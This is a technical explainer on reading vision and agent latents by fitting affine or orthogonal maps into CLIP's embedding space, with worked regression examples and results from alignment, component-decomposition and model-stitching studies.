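# Linear Maps from Vision and Agent Representations into Text-Image Embedding Spaces

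## Text-image embedding spaces and the latents of agents

A neural network that processes images turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes its output from that list. The numbers are unlabeled, so an engineer cannot tell by looking at them whether a robot's vision system has registered a cup. One way around this is to fit a linear map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, or an affine map, which also adds a constant. The map takes the vectors into a space where another model has already placed both images and texts, so they can be compared with words. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei et al., 2023) did this for ordinary image models. *GenRL* (2024) connected a video-language space to the internal states of an agent that learns by trial and error.

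An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector. It is frozen when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. A latent is the vector, or set of vectors, that a model or agent uses to represent its input or situation. A vector is usually called an embedding when its position relative to other vectors carries the meaning.

### Contrastive training on images and captions

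The best-known space of this kind belongs to CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs.

Training uses cosine similarity to compare vectors. For vectors x and y this is x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity is x·y.

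At each training step the model takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion cosines per step. Training then adjusts both encoders so that each image is more similar to its own text than to the others. For image i, the quantity to make small is

−log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ]

where yᵢ is the vector of the image's own text, the sum runs over all texts in the batch, and t is a scale that the model learns as it goes. A second term does the same for each text against all the images. This is contrastive training. It treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, which is often false: two photographs of dogs in one batch count as mismatches for each other's captions.

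The fraction in the formula depends only on differences between cosines, so adding 0.2 to every cosine in the batch leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't require a photograph and its caption to have a cosine near 1. In practice, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, which is known as the modality gap.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the competition within the batch with a yes-or-no judgement on each pair. Their model, SigLIP, computes the probability that image i and text j belong together as 1 / (1 + exp(−(t xᵢ·yⱼ + β))), where β is a learned offset. This loss clearly outperformed the older one in batches below about 16,000 pairs, and the advantage shrank as batches grew. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept the pairwise loss, added captioning and image-only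 training tasks, and drew on 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. Contrastive training of paired encoders remains the dominant way to obtain general-purpose visual representations, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026).

### Zero-shot classification as a text query

Once the two encoders share a space, a user can classify an image without further training. Suppose for simplicity that vectors have two entries instead of several hundred. A photograph has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the text "dog" has (0.8, 0.6) and the text "car" has (1, 0), all of length 1. The photograph's cosine with "dog" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its cosine with "car" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, so the classifier selects "dog". This procedure is called zero-shot because it uses no labelled examples of the candidate classes. It is the simplest case of a text query, which scores an image for a concept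 by the cosine between their vectors.

CLIP's percentages depend on t and on which words are in the list. With the same two cosines, "dog" gets 97% when t = 10 and 59% when t = 1. A photograph of a wolf may get a high percentage for "dog" if the only alternative is "car". SigLIP's formula scores each pair by itself, so its percentages need not add up to 100. At the values from which Zhai and colleagues start training (t = 10, β = −10), the two pairs would get 40% and 2%.

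The wording of the text also matters, because captions on the web are rarely a single noun. Radford and colleagues put each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." For ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, they averaged the text vectors from 80 templates. This average serves as the concept vector. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet with these vectors, about the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled images. The newer encoders do better. In a comparison by Tschannen and colleagues, a CLIP model of a common smaller size scores 68.3%, SigLIP 2 at the same size and resolution scores 78.2%, and the largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%.

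CLIP did much worse on some other tasks, such as counting objects. Methods that use its embedding space to interpret another model inherit this weakness.

### Latents in classifiers, self-supervised encoders and agents

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its last layer computes a score for each class from a vector, often about 2,000 numbers long, which is usually called the classifier's latent. Training shapes this vector to separate the classes, and properties that aren't classes can help, as stripes help to tell a zebra from a horse. Earlier layers also produce vectors, and one of these is sometimes a better choice. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025) found that the strongest general-purpose embeddings of its contrastively trained network came from intermediate layers.

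A self-supervised vision encoder learns from images without labels. In the DINO family of encoders, one copy of the network, the student, receives part of an image and learns to reproduce the vector that a second copy, the teacher, computes from the whole image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv3, a recent member of the family, learned from 1.7 billion images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports tests in which small classifiers on top of the frozen encoder mark out objects and estimate depth. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) uses the encoder as the vision component of a robot's policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions.

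An agent's latent can hold information that is missing from the current image. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes the true state of the environment from the latent, which the agent computes from its history of observations and actions. If the agent saw a key go into a drawer ten steps ago and the drawer is now shut, the key is not in the current image, but a latent with memory can still represent it. Two identical images may therefore correspond to different latents. The latent may also misrepresent the environment, since it depends on what the agent has seen.

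Many agents add a world model, a network that predicts how the latent will change with the agent's actions, so that the agent can plan using those predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard example, DreamerV3. DreamerV3 keeps a memory vector h and updates it at every step from the previous memory, image code and action. An encoder then combines h with the new image to produce an image code z, and h and z together form the latent. The model learns to use this latent to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image. It also learns to predict the next z from h alone. An actor network picks actions from the latent, and a critic network estimates future reward. Both learn from sequences that the world model predicts.

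In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a world model that receives pixels and actions but no rewards or text. Its encoder turns a single frame into a latent, and a predictor estimates the next frame's latent from recent latents and actions. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted final latent is closest to the goal's.

Training an encoder to make its latents predictable does not ensure that they contain useful information. An encoder that gave every frame the same vector would make the next latent perfectly predictable, but the vector would carry no information about the frame. Maes and colleagues therefore add a second loss term that forces the latents to spread out. Zhu describes a milder problem, in which a latent keeps what is easy to predict and drops what matters for control. If a concept cannot be found in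 an agent's latent, the agent may never have stored it.

### Labelled probes and maps into a shared space

None of these latents has its own text encoder, and CLIP's text encoder cannot be used with them directly. The vectors usually have a different number of dimensions from CLIP's, and even when the number matches, the axes are arbitrary. Suppose another encoder gives the earlier photograph the vector (0.8, −0.6), which is CLIP's vector rotated by 90 degrees. If this encoder rotates all its vectors in the same way, the distances and angles between images are the same as in CLIP, and the encoder is just as useful to an agent. But the photograph's cosine similarity is now 0.28 with "dog" and 0.80 with "car", so the text query gives the wrong answer. Rotating the vector back restores the original values of 0.96 and 0.60.

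The older method does not use CLIP. A researcher collects examples with and without a concept, records their latents and fits a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the latent. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent's entries plus a constant. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) fitted linear probes to separate pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. They called the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary a concept activation vector. Some concepts needed only about 30 images from a search engine. Because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, they repeated the fit, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and kept only concepts that had a consistent effect on the image classifier's output.

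Linear probes also work on agents' world models. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted them to two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, using 10,000 frames per game from Atari's Breakout and Pong and the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. In Breakout, the best IRIS probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it predicted 85% of the variance; for the vertical position, the R² was 0.58. The probe for the paddle reached 0.999, but the ball result is more informative because a probe on the raw pixels did equally well on the paddle and failed completely on the ball.

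Every new concept needs a new set of labels. A game's memory can supply labels for the position of a ball, but not for "cluttered" or "about to fall". Moayeri and colleagues avoided this need by passing the same images through a model trained without text and through CLIP's image encoder, then fitting one affine map from the first model's vectors to CLIP's. Any phrase the text encoder accepts can then be used as a query, with no further training and no labelled examples of the concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the same property to obtain its concept vectors.

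The two remedies are closer than they look. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats zero-shot classification as a set of linear probes whose weights come from the text encoder, and the point carries over to a mapped latent. Write the map as Wz + b, where z is the latent, and let c be a concept vector of length 1. Then

c·(Wz + b) = (Wᵀc)·z + c·b

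which is a linear probe on the original latent, with weights Wᵀc. Taking the cosine divides this by the length of the mapped vector, and for a given latent that length is the same for every concept, so the ranking of concepts does not change. What differs is where the weights come from. A labelled probe gets them from examples of the concept in the model under study, and a text query gets them from CLIP's idea of the phrase, passed back through the map.

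A text query needs no labelled examples, unlike a linear probe, but it is usually less exact. Even in CLIP's own space, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot classification did about as well on average as a linear probe trained on four labelled examples per class, and the probe improved with more labels. A failed text query is also harder to diagnose, because the latent may lack the concept, the map may have lost it, or CLIP may not represent it well.

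### Fit, reading and use

Three questions about a mapped latent are easy to confuse. The first is whether it lands near CLIP's embedding of the same image. The second is whether comparing mapped latents with a text query for a concept separates scenes that contain the concept from scenes that do not. The third is whether the agent acts on the concept.

A map can predict 99% of the variance in CLIP's vectors and still miss a concept entirely if the concept accounts for only the remaining 1%. Successfully reading a concept from a latent also doesn't mean that the concept is prominent there. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can recover a quantity that accounts for only a small part of the representation's variance.

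Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention, because use is a causal question. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one that Elazar and colleagues applied to language models. They found a concept's direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured how much performance changed. Kim and colleagues used a gentler version for classifiers, computing whether a small step along the concept's direction would raise the score of a class. Zhang moved the internal states of IRIS along the probe directions and found that the model's predictions changed more the further the states moved, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network's output, and Zhang gives no comparison with random directions. The test also measured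 the world model's predictions rather than the agent's choice of actions.

How much of a latent can affect an agent's choice of action depends on how the agent is built. DreamerV3's actor can learn to give no weight to the colour of a wall, however clearly the latent records it. LeWorldModel's planner measures distance to the goal across the whole latent, so the wall's colour can affect the choice unless it comes out the same whichever actions the planner considers.

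## Fitting an affine map from a frozen encoder to CLIP

Fitting an alignment map requires two frozen encoders and a large set of unlabeled images. Each image has a latent z in the encoder under study and an embedding x from CLIP's image encoder. The fit finds the matrix W and the vector b that bring Wz + b as close as possible to x on average. CLIP's text encoder is used only after the map is fitted.

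Moayeri and colleagues fitted the map on ImageNet's training images, using CLIP ViT-B/16, whose embeddings have 512 entries. A ResNet-50's latents have 2,048 entries, so W has about a million for that encoder. The researchers kept the map affine because a more flexible function could change the meaning of the latents, and the results of a text query would then reflect the function as much as the encoder.

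### The least-squares solution

The quantity to make small is the mean squared distance between the mapped latents and CLIP's embeddings,

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖Wzᵢ + b − xᵢ‖²

where n is the number of images. A squared length is a sum over entries, so this amounts to 512 ordinary linear regressions side by side. Each one predicts a single entry of CLIP's embedding from all the entries of the latent.

The minimum has an exact formula. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = x̄ − Wz̄, where the bars mark averages over the images, so the map always sends the average latent to the average embedding. Doing the same for W gives

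W = S_xz S_zz⁻¹

with S_xz = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ and S_zz = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ. The matrix S_xz records how each entry of the embedding varies with each entry of the latent, and S_zz records how the latent's entries vary with one another.

Suppose both vectors have one entry, and three images have latents 0, 1 and 2 and targets 1, 3 and 4. The average latent is 1 and the average target is 2.67. Then S_xz = (−1)(−1.67) + (0)(0.33) + (1)(1.33) = 3 and S_zz = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The slope is 3/2 = 1.5, the intercept is 2.67 − 1.5 = 1.17, and the map outputs 1.17, 2.67 and 4.17.

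The formula fails if S_zz has no inverse. This happens when some entries of the latent are exact combinations of others, and it always happens when there are fewer images than entries. Even with somewhat more images than that, the fit follows the quirks of the sample. Ridge regression guards against this by adding α times the sum of the squared entries of W to the total squared error. The solution becomes

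W = S_xz (S_zz + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, include this version among the maps they fit between face-recognition models. In the small example, α = 1 lowers the slope to 3/(2 + 1) = 1 and raises the intercept to 1.67.

The effect of a given α depends on the scale of the latents. If we divide every latent in the example by 10, plain least squares still makes the same predictions, with a slope of 15. Ridge with α = 1 gives a slope of only 0.29, so it outputs nearly the same number for all three images.

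Moayeri and colleagues fitted W and b with stochastic gradient descent instead of the formula, making small improvements on batches of images over six passes through the data. They used a small weight decay, which acts much like a ridge penalty. Before fitting, they rescaled each encoder's latents to a common variance, which they call crucial because some encoders produce vectors with very little variance.

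### Querying the mapped latents

Once W and b are fixed, a text query takes one matrix multiplication and one cosine similarity. Moayeri and colleagues built each concept vector from the usual templates. For a setting such as "in a tree", they also filled in the name of every ImageNet class and averaged over all of them, so that the vector would not be biased towards any one object. Skipping this step gave similar results.

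They first checked the queries by eye. With a ResNet from the DINO family, the classes that scored highest for "in a tree" were ones whose photographs often show an animal in a tree. The query "red food" picked out the class American lobster, and within that class, photographs of uncooked lobsters scored lowest.

Searches for several concepts at once used a threshold for each concept, set in standard deviations from that concept's mean score. A search for skis without snow or people kept images that scored at least four standard deviations above the mean for "skis", at least two below it for "snow" and at least one below it for "human". Searching with a single phrase containing "not" worked worse, because CLIP's text encoder often doesn't account for negation.

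### R² and retained accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a map fits, and both should come from images that the fit did not use. The first is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (Wzᵢ + b)‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

which is the share of the variance in CLIP's embeddings that the map predicts. A perfect map gets 1. A map that outputs the average embedding for every image gets 0. In the small example the errors are −0.17, 0.33 and −0.17, and their squares add up to 0.17. The targets' squared distances from their own average add up to 4.67, so R² = 1 − 0.17/4.67 = 0.96. The ridge map with α = 1 gets 0.86, at least on these three points.

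Where the latent predicts an entry of the embedding poorly, least squares predicts a value close to that entry's average, so the mapped vectors vary less than the real embeddings. On the images used for the fit, their variance is exactly R² times that of the real embeddings. At R² = 0.6, the scores for a text query usually vary less across mapped latents than across CLIP's own embeddings. A threshold set on CLIP's embeddings will therefore be wrong for mapped latents. Setting the threshold in standard deviations of the mapped scores avoids the problem.

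The second number is retained accuracy, which is the accuracy of the target model's classifier on mapped latents divided by its accuracy on the target model's own features. If the classifier is right on 80% of images with the model's own features and on 72% with mapped latents, retained accuracy is 0.90. CLIP has no classification layer, but concept vectors for the class names can serve as one.

A map can score well on R² and poorly on retained accuracy, or the reverse. R² weights every direction by its variance, including directions unrelated to the classes, while retained accuracy depends only on errors that change the predicted class. Retained accuracy can even exceed 1 if the source encoder separates the classes better than the target does. Moayeri and colleagues found this with supervised vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. Other models'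 classifiers were more accurate on the transformers' mapped latents than on those models' own features.

### Fits between 27 models

Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps between many pairs of models. Nineteen of the models were trained only on ImageNet: ordinary ResNets, ResNets trained to resist adversarial images, supervised transformers, and self-supervised ResNets and transformers. The other eight were CLIP models trained on three collections of captioned images.

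Many of the maps had an R² above 0.6. The fit was better between models with the same architecture or the same kind of training. The maps into CLIP kept most of the accuracy, even though an R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. Evidently, much of what separates ImageNet's classes lies in the part of CLIP's embedding that an affine map can predict from other encoders.

A random fifth of the ImageNet training images, about 250,000, was enough to fit a map that reached roughly the target's accuracy. Images from about a third of the classes were also enough, which is more informative because it means the map works for kinds of object that were absent from the fit. Both tests used SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet, as the target rather than CLIP, so a map into CLIP may need more or fewer images.

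In the same experiments, Moayeri and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They kept the top 40 components of each model and fitted the map between those. If each component of one model tracks the same-numbered component of the other, the large entries of W lie on its diagonal. They measured how much of each row's squared weight fell within five places of the diagonal. If the weight were spread evenly, a row in the middle would have 11/40 of it, or about 28%, in that range.

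Among CLIP models, W was almost diagonal. Ordinary ResNets and self-supervised ResNets also matched well within their own groups, especially in the leading components. The leading directions of supervised transformers did not line up one to one, but a linear map between them could still work because W can mix components.

### Coarse classes and shifted images

A good fit does not guarantee that text queries work, so Moayeri and colleagues tested the queries separately, using new categories made by grouping ImageNet's classes. In one task with 17 categories, such as salamander, turtle and lizard, self-supervised transformers reached 85% accuracy, where guessing would get about 6%. These encoders were trained without class labels and on roughly 0.3% as many images as the CLIP model. They had about 25 million parameters, compared with about 80 million for CLIP.

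The photographs used to fit the map included many salamanders and turtles, so CLIP's embeddings of those photographs gave the fit target positions for such animals. However, the map cannot add information that a latent lacks, so the 85% result shows that the latents already contained the categories in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Images unlike ImageNet's photographs are a harder test of the map, because they differ from the data used to train the encoder and fit the map. Moayeri and colleagues used tiny pictures of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, somewhat larger ones from STL-10, grey pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of celebrities classified by hair colour. They adjusted the prompts to suit the images, using "a pixelated photo of a {}" for CIFAR-10, for example. The encoders remained strong zero-shot classifiers, and in a few cases they beat the CLIP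 model whose text encoder had supplied the concept vectors. Results were much more mixed for digits, shapes and colours.

The scores can also describe a shift between datasets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs taken in people's homes, and classifiers trained on ImageNet do badly on it. With latents from a ResNet-50, the scores for "indoors" were significantly higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so a single query identified one difference between the two sets. The same scores can be the inputs to a classifier that uses only named concepts, and a language model can turn mapped vectors back into words.

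The map can also be fitted for a single classification task instead of by regression, by adjusting W and b so that each mapped latent scores highest for the name of its own class. This needs labels, and it lets the map discard anything that doesn't help separate those classes. Moayeri and colleagues compared the two methods on four encoders and found that regression did about 5 points worse on tasks close to ImageNet and about 11 points better on unrelated ones, such as textures and hair colour. Regression is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't yet know which concepts to ask about.

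They mention two further options that stay closer to the encoder under study. One is to replace the true labels with the encoder's own predictions, mistakes included. The other is to find, without using images, a W and b that make the target's classifier, applied after the map, equivalent to the source's original classifier. They call the second a promising direction for future work.

### Why direction matters

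Maps into CLIP did better than maps out of it. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions, since a regression with fewer inputs has less to predict from. For example, the outputs of an affine map from two entries to three all lie on a plane, so the map misses any part of the target off that plane. In general, the R² of a map from d entries, measured on the images used to fit it, cannot exceed the share of the target's variance in the target's top d principal components. The outputs of a map from CLIP's 512 entries to a ResNet-50's 2,048 span at most a quarter of the target space's dimensions.

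This limit may matter less than one would expect from the raw numbers, because many of a latent's entries are nearly redundant. The small transformers in the DINO family have latents of 384 entries, fewer than CLIP's 512, and self-supervised transformers still did well on the 17 categories.

Moayeri and colleagues also fitted a map in the reverse direction, from CLIP into the encoder's space, and compared the mapped concept vectors with the original latents. This worked less well, and they suggest the number of dimensions as a possible reason here too. The modality gap is another plausible cause, because the reverse map is trained on CLIP's image embeddings but applied to text embeddings, which lie in a different region. A map from latents into CLIP avoids this problem because it receives only image latents.

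Fitting a regression in the reverse direction also doesn't invert the original one. In the small example, the forward slope is 1.5, so its inverse has a slope of 1/1.5 = 0.67, but predicting the latents from the targets by least squares gives a slope of 3/4.67 = 0.64. The product of the two fitted slopes, 1.5 × 0.64, equals R², so mapping values to the other space and back shrinks them towards their average unless the fit is perfect.

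*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* fits maps in both directions with the same objective, because its method edits vectors in CLIP's space and sends them back to the classifier. To check the maps, the paper used a linear probe in the classifier's own space to score images for a concept before and after the round trip. The average score for "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet-18, and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19, an older network with latents of 4,096 entries. The paper attributes the weaker result to the large difference in dimensions. The loss could come mostly from the map back to the classifier, which has to rebuild 4,096 entries from 512.

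An exact algebraic inverse did even worse. Erasing "wheels" from vectors in CLIP's space and sending them back through the pseudoinverse of W raised the probe's score for wheels from 0.93 to 10.6. With the fitted return map, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The pseudoinverse greatly magnifies any direction that W had shrunk, so it can turn a small edit into a very large change.

### Orthogonal and multilayer maps

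A stricter alternative allows W only to rotate or reflect the latents, which preserves all distances and angles. Finding the best such W is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It also has an exact solution, W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of S_xz computed from centred vectors. In one dimension, W can only be 1 or −1, so the small example gets a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.86.

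An orthogonal map cannot stretch one direction and shrink another, so it fits well only if the two spaces already have nearly the same shape. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) shows that if two models give approximately the same dot products between items, some orthogonal map aligns them closely. The method also requires equal dimensions, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, although one can pad the shorter vectors with zeros. The same paper cites an experiment in which Procrustes aligned the later layers of convolutional networks trained from different random weights as accurately as a general linear map did.

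In face-recognition experiments, Rubab and colleagues fitted maps on 70% of the people in a dataset and then tried to match photographs of the remaining people across two models. On a set of 5,000 frontal photographs, matching between CLIP and ALIGN, another model trained on images and captions, succeeded 0.2% of the time without a map and 94.6% with an orthogonal one. For pairs of specialised face models on the same set, the orthogonal map did better than plain least squares once (98.5% against 97.6%) and worse twice (78.0% against 83.7%, and 76.7% against 82.3%). On a set ten times larger, both methods exceeded 99.8%. With few images, the choice between them depends on whether the two spaces have the same shape.

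*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found that an orthogonal map between the image embeddings of two CLIP models also aligns their text embeddings, even when the models' embeddings differ in size. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) aligned DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, with CLIP's image encoder. The match was worst for objects that tend to have writing on them, such as banners, pennants and scoreboards. Training on captions encourages CLIP to represent writing, whereas DINOv2 was trained without captions.

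A multilayer map is more flexible than an affine map. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared image embeddings in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, before and after the layer that passes them to its language model. A nonlinear network reconstructed the earlier embeddings from the later ones with much lower error than Procrustes did. This is weak evidence about affine maps in general, because Procrustes is the most restricted kind.

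A flexible map has a drawback when the purpose is to interpret an encoder. A large enough network could compute a concept from simpler features in the latent, and a query would then succeed partly because of the map's computation. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* mentions a small multilayer network as an option for VGG19 but uses a linear map. ZSNLE, a method described in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), uses a multilayer network to map CLIP's text embeddings to the weights of a classifier's last layer.

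CLIP learned from ordinary web images, so its image encoder may not represent radar images well. *Preserving the Manifold* (2026) therefore trains a bridge from radar images towards CLIP's text embeddings of their captions, rather than its image embeddings. It keeps the text encoder frozen because the available captions are synthetic and noisy.

### A separate map for each component

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, wanted to describe the parts of a vision transformer that produce the latent, which a single map treats as a whole. The transformer's attention heads, which move information between patches, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each patch separately, each add a vector to a running total. The final latent is therefore a sum, z = u₁ + … + u_N. Their program RepDecompose recovers the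 terms by working backwards through the network's computation until it reaches a nonlinear step. It counts only what each component adds directly, not its influence through later components.

The same matrix can map every term, since Wz = Wu₁ + … + Wu_N, but the fit constrains only the sum, so the individual mapped terms could be wrong as long as their errors cancel. CompAlign instead gives each component i its own linear map fᵢ and fits all the maps together so that f₁(u₁) + … + f_N(u_N) points in the direction of CLIP's embedding.

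So many separate maps could easily distort the picture. Suppose a head responds strongly to shape and weakly to texture. A map that shrank the shape direction and stretched the texture direction would make it look like a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore ask for two conditions:

1. Within a component, if u is no longer than v, then fᵢ(u) is no longer than fᵢ(v).
2. Between components, if u is no longer than v, then fᵢ(u) is no longer than fⱼ(v).

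The first condition requires each fᵢ to map vectors of equal length to vectors of equal length, so fᵢ multiplies every length by the same constant. The second requires all the maps to share that constant, k. A linear map that scales every length equally also preserves angles, so each fᵢ must be an orthogonal map times k.

CompAlign encourages its maps fᵢ to be orthogonal but doesn't require it. Its loss is the average of 1 minus the cosine between the maps' summed output and CLIP's embedding, plus a penalty for departing from orthogonality, λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖. The maps can't be exactly orthogonal when the latent has more entries than CLIP's embedding, because each map must then send some directions to zero.

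Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet. DeiT's classification layer has a vector for each class, so they could label each component without CLIP, using the ten classes along which the component's output varies most. They then used the maps and CLIP's text encoder to produce a second list of ten classes for each component, and counted how many classes the two lists shared.

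| Maps from DeiT into CLIP | Share of the ten classes that match | Cosine distance to CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty (CompAlign) | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement comes from having separate maps, and the ordering conditions add a little more. All three do better than chance, since two random lists of ten out of 1,000 classes would share about 1% of their entries. Even CompAlign gets fewer than two of the ten classes right on average. Exact matching is strict, because "bookcase" counts as a miss when the answer is "library", but a list of words for a single component still deserves caution.

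Groups of components gave more useful results. Balasubramanian and colleagues scored each component for a feature such as "location" by how closely its mapped output tracked the whole mapped latent along related concept vectors, such as "beach", "forest" and "city". They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which a classifier may rely on the background. In each model, they picked the ten components tied most to location and least to birds, and replaced their outputs with the average. Accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately rose from 73% to 82% for DeiT and from 80% to 91% for a DINO transformer. Accuracy fell slightly for waterbirds on water, where the background had been a helpful clue. These results suggest that the selected components carried information about the background and that the classifications depended on it. They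 are much better evidence for this than the word lists, because the experiment changed the network itself.

### The affine map in later explanation methods

For their 2025 method TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues kept the original objective, CLIP model and training procedure, with 20% of ImageNet's training images. They reused the published maps where these existed, but changed the vector that goes into the map.

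The TEXTER paper objects that a query on the latent of a whole image describes what is visible, whether or not it affected the classifier's decision. For one photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", the original method returned "cushions". TEXTER first finds the units in the network that contributed most to the prediction and generates a synthetic image that activates them strongly. It then encodes that image, applies the affine map and compares the result with about 130 candidate descriptions. For the same photograph, it returned "whisker spots".

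## What a good linear fit shows about two models

Moayeri and colleagues concluded from the success of their maps that very different encoders represent images in similar ways. They also argued that an affine map changes the content of a latent very little, so a text query shows what the encoder itself learned. These two conclusions rest on different arguments and fail in different ways.

The similarity argument is about the two models:

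1. A linear map carries model A's latents onto model B's with little error, on images that the fit did not use.
2. A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix directions, but it cannot build structure that A's latents lack.
3. So the structure of B's latents is already present in A's.
4. So A and B represent the world in similar ways.

The simplicity argument is about a single concept:

1. A text query scores a mapped latent by a weighted sum of the latent's entries plus a constant, apart from a division by the mapped vector's length.
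2. A weighted sum is too simple to compute a new concept.
3. The query separates images that show the concept from images that don't.
4. So the source latent already contained the concept.

Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the two models have similar representations. A latent with 2,048 entries could reproduce all 512 entries of CLIP's embedding and use its other directions for things that CLIP ignores. The simplicity argument also has a weak point in its claim that the latent already "contained" the information, because the linear map's weights come from CLIP and the images used for fitting.

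### Stitching one network to another

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether two networks capture the same visual information. In one method, they trained a small stitching layer to connect the early layers of one frozen network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. If the combined network still classifies well, the receiver can use the sender's latents.

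*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) uses stitching to test whether trained networks all differ internally or successful ones are all alike. It measures the stitching penalty, which is the combined network's error minus the receiving network's own error.

The results supported the view that successful networks learn similar representations. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points in accuracy. Stitching self-supervised ResNet-50s to one trained on labels lost at most about 5 points. The early layers of a network trained only to tell animals from objects were as good as those of a network trained on all ten classes. Feeding representations from a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000 improved the second network's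 performance, so the weaker network could use what the better one had learned.

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. Suppose an image's latent has cosines of 0.96 and 0.60 with the latents of two anchor images. If a second encoder's latents are the same except for a rotation, it gives the same two cosines, so a network that takes these cosines as input can work with either encoder. This method fits no layer between the encoders, so their agreement cannot come from a flexible map. It requires that the two encoders arrange the anchors and the other images in nearly the same way.

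Stitching layers and alignment maps are trained on different objectives. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes task loss matching, which trains the layer to make the receiver's final answers correct, from direct matching, which trains it to reproduce the receiver's latents. Bansal and colleagues used task loss matching. A regression into CLIP is direct matching, so it has to account for all the variation in CLIP's embeddings, including variation that doesn't affect a classification.

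### Linear maps into a language model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues tested whether the similarity extends to a model trained only on text. They kept an image encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, frozen, and trained one linear layer to turn the encoder's output into input vectors for GPT-J so that it would caption the image.

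The experiment compared three trained encoders with different amounts of language in their training. BEIT learned by predicting hidden parts of images. An NF-ResNet learned to classify images, so its training involved words only as class labels. CLIP learned from full captions. Two other encoders were untrained, with random weights. The table's caption score, CIDEr, rewards informative words that also appear in people's captions of the same image.

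| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score on NoCaps | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet, untrained | None | 5.0 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | Class labels | 28.5 | 43% |
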